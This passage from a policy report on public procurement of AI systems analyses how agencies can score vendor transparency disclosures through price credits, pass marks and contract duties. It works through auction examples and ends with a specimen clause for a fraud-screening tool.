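### Could disclosure save money?

Disclosure might save money by helping agencies avoid bad systems. No one has measured this effect for AI, but we can calculate how large it would need to be to cover the cost of a preference. If a preference adds $16,000 to a $400,000 purchase, and a failed system wastes the full $400,000, the preference breaks even by preventing one failure in every 25 purchases. For the $10 million purchase, preventing one in every 250 would be enough.

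Acea's scoring of its contractors is an encouraging precedent, because the estimated benefit from fewer blackouts was three times the worst-case increase in prices. But Acea scored safety and the quality of work on site, which affect blackouts much more directly than a model card affects whether an AI system works.

A transparency preference might also save money by making it easier to switch models or providers. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that GSA's final clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the buyer's own tests. An agency could then find out that a replacement performs worse before its staff have to rely on it. More than 230 companies argued in a letter, which Nvidia submitted to GSA, that open-weight models help users avoid dependence on a single provider. Many of these companies have a commercial interest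 in such models, and neither source estimates the savings.

Vendors may also charge for making it easier to switch to another service. GSA's June draft barred contractors from imposing extra costs that would materially impair the government's ability to move its data to another service. The Coalition wanted GSA to drop the reference to costs, arguing that contractors should be able to recover what they spend on non-standard exports. If contractors can't charge for these exports separately, they will probably include some of the cost in their bids.

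Disclosure could still produce substantial savings if it brought a second vendor into a renewal that would otherwise have had only one. In the example above, that would cut the expected price by $26,667, more than the estimated cost of the preference. A model card alone would not be enough, because the rival would need to know what the current system does, how well it works, and how to get the agency's data out.

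## Which scoring rules hold up when vendors respond strategically?

The scoring rules that hold up best give each disclosure a fixed monetary value, are based on specific facts about one version of the product, and don't depend on what other vendors bid. Nobody has tested such a rule in AI purchasing. The case for it rests on auction theory, re-scored tenders for other goods and services, and vendors' answers to governments' open questions.

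### When a losing bid decides the winner

Many buyers give the lowest bid full points for price and every other bid a proportion of them. Suppose a solicitation gives 60 points for price (60 × lowest bid ÷ own bid), 30 for technical quality and 10 for transparency. A and B sell equally good products, but only A discloses:

| | Bid | Technical points | Transparency points | Total if A and B bid | Total if C bids too |
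|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 10 | 88 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 67.5 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | – | 60 |

C finishes last, but its bid changes the winner from B to A. It shrinks B's lead over A on price from 12 points to 7.5, while A's lead on transparency stays at 10. C's bid also increases the premium A can charge for disclosure. Against B alone, A could charge up to 96, or 20% more than B, and still tie. With C bidding, A could charge up to 109, or 36% more than B.

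A could therefore ask a friendly firm to submit a cheap bid that it doesn't expect to win. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij warn of this kind of bid rigging in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (2017). *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), by the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, gives a similar example and notes that B might get the extra bid thrown out as abnormally low or too poor in quality. But a more serious bid from C can also make A the winner. If C bids 60 and earns 15 technical points, it ties with B on 75 and A wins with 76.

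Stilger and colleagues re-scored 315 real tenders under this price formula. Removing a losing bid changed the winner in only 0.07% of cases, and removing the winner changed which bid ranked next in 1.9%. These rates measure accidental changes, and a firm that set out to change the result could presumably do so more often.

The 1.9% matters if an agency rejects a winner for a false claim. In a Dutch case that Stilger and colleagues describe, a municipality dropped its chosen supplier because the product lacked a promised feature. When it reapplied the formula, the third-placed firm overtook the second, which sued and lost. The court did find that the municipality should have said beforehand whether it would re-score.

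The British government discourages scoring prices relative to each other. Its *Bid Evaluation guidance note* (2021) tells departments not to do so without a specific business reason and senior approval, and its *Guidance on Assessing Competitive Tenders* (2024) warns that the practice can harm value for money.

One alternative in the 2021 note is to divide each price by the bid's quality score and choose the lowest result. C can't affect the order of A and B under that rule, but the vendors with the worst products would gain the most from transparency documents. If each adds 10 points for transparency, a vendor with 30 technical points can raise its price by a third without worsening its result, while a vendor with 10 can double its price.

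A 5% price credit avoids both problems if it is a percentage of A's own bid. A's bid of 100 then counts as 95 and B's as 80, whether or not C takes part. If the credit is instead 5% of the lowest rival bid, as in California's formula, C can change the ranking of A and B. Suppose A bids 83. Against B alone, A gets a credit of 4, so its bid counts as 79 and beats B's 80. If C bids 50, the credit falls to 2.5 and A's bid counts as 80.5, which puts B ahead of A even if C loses on quality.

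Vendors can also work out in advance what a credit is worth. In a 2006 handbook chapter comparing scoring rules, Dini, Pacini and Valletti pointed out that a bidder can't predict its own score when the score depends on rivals' bids. Stilger and colleagues add that predictable formulas may lead to lower prices. Most predictable formulas require the buyer to estimate a market price, and a bad estimate can distort the result. A buyer offering a monetary credit doesn't need this estimate and only has to decide what the disclosure is worth.

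### How much should disclosure count?

Suppliers pay attention to weights. Ballesteros-Pérez, Skitmore and colleagues found in *Scoring Rules and Competitive Behavior in Best-Value Construction Auctions* that Spanish builders responded to scoring rules in significant and predictable ways. But a weight expressed in points can mislead the buyer who sets it.

Stilger and colleagues show this with office printers. A buyer gives 70 points for price, using the formula above, and 10 for each of three quality criteria. These four bids tie:

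| Quality criteria met | Bid | Extra price for the last criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | €180,000 | – |
| One | €210,000 | €30,000 |
| Two | €252,000 | €42,000 |
| Three | €315,000 | €63,000 |

If one criterion were transparency, the reward for meeting it would depend on how many of the other criteria a vendor met, even if the buyer thought it had set a single reward. The same 10 points would be worth €30,000 to a vendor that met no other criterion and €63,000 to one that met both of the others.

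A heavy weight on quality can also leave the winner free to charge almost anything. When Stilger and colleagues gave quality 80% of the points and multiplied the winner's price by 50, the same bidder still won in about 10% of tenders under this formula, because its lead on quality was larger than the most points it could lose on price.

An agency can avoid both problems by stating the credit as a dollar amount. The amount should depend mainly on what the documents cost to produce, because that cost rises much more slowly than the contract price. A 5% credit is worth $20,000 on a $400,000 purchase, enough to pay for a decent test report. On a $10 million purchase it is worth $500,000, which pays for the same report many times over and makes a false claim far more tempting.

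The agency should base the credit on information it can realistically get, which excludes a frontier developer's training data. Che's result on underweighting quality is a reason to set the credit slightly below the information's full value, provided the agency has included the information's value to the public.

### One pass mark or several steps?

A single pass mark lets vendors choose the easiest way to reach it. Take a specialist vendor that could disclose three things. Per contract won, a list of known limits costs it $2,000, error rates cost $7,000 and an account of its training data costs $30,000. The agency has $20,000 of credit to offer:

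| Rule | What the vendor discloses |
|---|---|
| $20,000 for all three | Nothing |
| $20,000 for any two | Limits and error rates |
| $6,667 for each | Limits only |
| $3,000 for limits, $17,000 for error rates | Limits and error rates |

The second and fourth rules get the same result from this vendor. But a vendor with embarrassing error rates and a small, well-documented dataset would respond to the second rule by disclosing its limits and its data instead of its error rates. The fourth rule gives no credit for that substitution. The fourth rule also lets the agency put most of the money on the facts it needs, but it works only if the agency knows roughly what each item costs.

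The field evidence supports weighting items separately. Acea's contractors improved most on the items with the most weight, and Amsterdam gives its emissions discount in five steps. Neither case directly compares steps with a pass mark.

Having several scoring bands doesn't help if most vendors land in the same one. The UK Government's 2021 note warns that bids bunch together when there are few bands, and suggests spacing the bands unevenly. But fine distinctions between "good" and "very good" answers give a corrupt or careless official more room to move the score. An agency can get finer scores without that risk by adding more yes-or-no facts.

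### Specific answers and useful content

Open-ended questions make it easy for vendors to answer evasively. In the GovAI FactSheets, Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors wrote that they updated their systems "frequently" or had trained them on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", answers that could describe nearly any product. Some vendors left the question on responsible AI blank or supplied a broken link.

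A better form would ask how many cases the vendor tested, where they came from, which version of the product it used, and how many errors of each kind the product made. Officials can mark each of those facts as present or absent. Kuehnert and colleagues contrast open prompts with New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which specifies the measure of bias auditors must calculate. They recommend comparing the two approaches but did not do so. Even a better form wouldn't remove vendors' other reasons for withholding information.

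Open questions still help an agency judge how a vendor would handle an unfamiliar problem. The UK Government's 2021 note recommends closed questions for firm commitments and open ones for telling good bids apart. An agency could therefore ask an open question about oversight and score the answer under technical quality, but give transparency credit only for facts.

Buyers should give credit for the facts a vendor discloses, whichever document they appear in. If a vendor's existing security report answers a question, a page reference should be enough, which saves small firms from rewriting what they already have. New documents that don't answer the question should earn nothing, so that padding a submission doesn't raise its score.

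A vendor with poor results will still hesitate to report them if the agency uses them to judge quality. The agency can solve this by judging quality only on its own secret test cases. The vendor then gains little by hiding a bad result, since the agency will see how the product performs anyway, and the vendor earns credit for reporting. This also keeps the reporting and quality criteria separate, which the 2021 note advises so that buyers don't count the same thing twice.

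### Publishing after the award

Public answers need a larger credit than confidential ones. If publication would cost a vendor $10,000 in lost advantage over its rivals, a public answer has to earn at least $10,000 more than a confidential one. If the gap is smaller, the vendor will answer confidentially, and the agency will pay for information that only it can see.

The agency can narrow the gap it needs by asking vendors to promise publication and holding only the winner to it. Losing vendors would then reveal nothing to their competitors, which should make small firms more willing to answer fully. But rivals can't challenge a false answer until after the award, and the public learns nothing about the losing products, some of which other agencies may be using.

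Confidentiality still makes sense for some details, such as prompts, security weaknesses and secret test cases. But a promise of confidentiality may not reassure vendors that fear public records requests. The solicitation should list which answers the agency expects to withhold under its public records law, without promising more than that law allows.

### Which version did the vendor test?

A vendor can report excellent results for one model and deliver another, so every answer should name the version tested, and the contract should require that version. If the product uses several models, the vendor should also say which requests each one handles.

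The named version will soon be out of date. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to plan for version control and to include in the contract procedures for returning to an earlier version. A duty to report only harmful changes, like GSA's, has little effect on a vendor that never tests its updates, so the change itself should trigger the duty. Before the vendor replaces a model, or alters instructions or filters in a way that could affect results, it should give the agency access to the new version so the agency can rerun its secret cases.

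Vendors may respond by calling every change minor. The contract can limit this by listing changes that always count as major, such as a new upstream model, and by letting the agency rerun its test cases without notice. A reseller can't promise to keep an old version forever, because the upstream developer may withdraw it, but it can promise to pass on any warning it receives and to keep the old version while the developer still supplies it.

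### A preference, a requirement or a contract duty?

*Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) proves that a buyer does better by scoring quality at its true value than by setting a minimum standard and choosing the lowest price. Under a minimum standard, every supplier offers the same quality, even when another level would suit it better. Scoring lets each supplier choose its own level, so all of them can make offers at least as good as before, and the winner faces stronger competition.

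Suppose a specialist can supply a product for $400,000 and document it for $10,000. A reseller can supply a similar product for $380,000, but documenting it would cost $60,000. They undercut each other until one stops. The last two columns subtract the value of any documents the agency receives from the price it pays:

| Rule | Winner and price if documents are worth $25,000 | Winner and price if they are worth $45,000 | Net cost at $25,000 | Net cost at $45,000 |
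|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Reseller, $400,000 | Reseller, $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Minimum requirement | Specialist, $440,000 | Specialist, $440,000 | $415,000 | $395,000 |
| Credit equal to the documents' value | Reseller, $385,000 | Specialist, $425,000 | $385,000 | $380,000 |

The credit has the lowest net cost in both cases. In the first case, though, the agency receives no documents and saves money because the specialist's credit forces the reseller to cut its price. An agency that considers documents essential should therefore not rely on a credit to get them.

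Asker and Cantillon's proof also assumes that the contract can specify quality and that suppliers can adjust it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a test report, but they fail for an account of training data that nobody can check or for facts that only an upstream developer knows. Scoring uncheckable claims would mostly help vendors willing to lie, so the agency should ask for records and inspection rights in the contract instead.

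A minimum requirement is best for information that is easy to provide and that the agency can't responsibly buy without, such as the model's name and known dangers. It also works where there is no scored contest. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Sourcing Toolkit* (2026) says buyers may demand evidence that a third party can verify when they set conditions for taking part, but the burden must be proportionate. It also describes reducing that burden by letting bidders declare that they qualify and asking only the winner for certificates.

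A contract duty is best for information that doesn't exist when the contract is awarded, such as notices of changes and results from live use. Every bidder must accept the duty, so it gives none of them an advantage. Its main weakness is enforcement. Acea, for example, had penalties but never used them.

US states seem to make little use of contract duties on transparency. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari's *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that 5.3% of provisions addressed transparency in an analysis of thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. That figure doesn't show how many contracts had at least one such provision, and one good clause may be enough. The paper recommends making vendor fact sheets a condition of both award and renewal. Including renewals is sensible, since a scoring preference has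 little force once an agency depends on a product, and some of these contracts last a decade or more.

Agencies can also turn a preference into a requirement over time. Once nearly every bidder reports error rates, the scoring credit for doing so no longer separates them, and a requirement would cover the few that still refuse. The agency could then offer the credit for something harder.

Vendors may anticipate that an agency will make optional disclosure compulsory once enough of them provide it. If only two or three compete, each might hold back to keep disclosure optional. A vendor with a large compliance staff might instead press for an early requirement that its smaller rivals can't meet. An agency can reduce both risks by publishing the condition for the change in advance, for example that 80% of bidders over two years have met the criterion and at least four of them sell competing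 products. It should make the change between purchases. The UK Government's 2024 guidance says buyers probably can't add or remove a pass/fail test when they refine their criteria partway through a procedure.

### A specimen clause

This clause is for a $400,000 fraud-screening tool. The agency has already set a short minimum requirement.

To compare bids, the agency will subtract the credits in the table from each price and add $4,000 for every percentage point of valid claims that the product wrongly flags in the agency's secret test. It will pay the winner the price it bid. Each answer must concern the version offered, and missing or general answers earn no credit. The winner must publish its public answers within 30 days of the award. Before changing a model, or any instruction or filter that could affect results, the contractor must give the agency 30 days to test the new version. It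 must then update its answers. If a credited answer is false, or the contractor fails to publish or update it, the agency may reduce the price by three times the credit or end the contract. If the agency rejects the winner, the bid with the next-lowest comparison price wins.

| Fact disclosed | Credit if public | Credit if confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of each kind, and number of cases, in every test of this version | $8,000 | $2,000 |
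| Enough detail for an outsider to repeat those tests | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Conditions in which errors are at least twice as common, with figures | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Every model used, and which requests each one handles | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The $4,000 charge is based on the agency screening 10,000 valid claims and spending $40 to correct each wrong flag. Vendors get no credit in the table for answers about training data, because the agency couldn't check them. A reseller can earn every credit without confidential information from its upstream developer.

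The UK Government's 2021 note advises buyers to try out a scoring formula on dummy bids, including low ones. Here are four:

| Bidder | Bid | Wrong flags in the agency's test | Credit | Comparison price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes all four facts | $405,000 | 4% | $20,000 | $401,000 |
| Discloses nothing extra | $395,000 | 4% | $0 | $411,000 |
| Sends ten vague documents | $398,000 | 4% | $0 | $414,000 |
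| Submits a cheap, poor product | $330,000 | 25% | $0 | $430,000 |

The open vendor wins, and the agency pays $10,000 more than the secretive vendor bid. The cheap bid doesn't change how the other bids rank, and removing any of those wouldn't change the order of the rest. The ten vague documents earn nothing. A vendor that publishes a flattering 1% error rate would still face a $16,000 charge if the agency's test found 4%.

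That vendor could still collect the $8,000 credit by leaving out its worse tests. The clause makes the omission a breach, but the agency would probably need an insider to discover it. An official could also leak the secret cases and help a vendor cut its measured error rate from 4% to 1%, which would be worth $12,000, more than any single credit in the table. To limit leaks, the agency could draw fresh cases for each purchase and let only a few people see them.

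A strong vendor could also decide that a $400,000 contract with the clause isn't worth the trouble. If the secretive bidder had not bid, the open vendor could have charged up to $418,000 and still beaten the firm with the vague documents. Before using the clause, an agency should ask likely bidders whether they would still bid.
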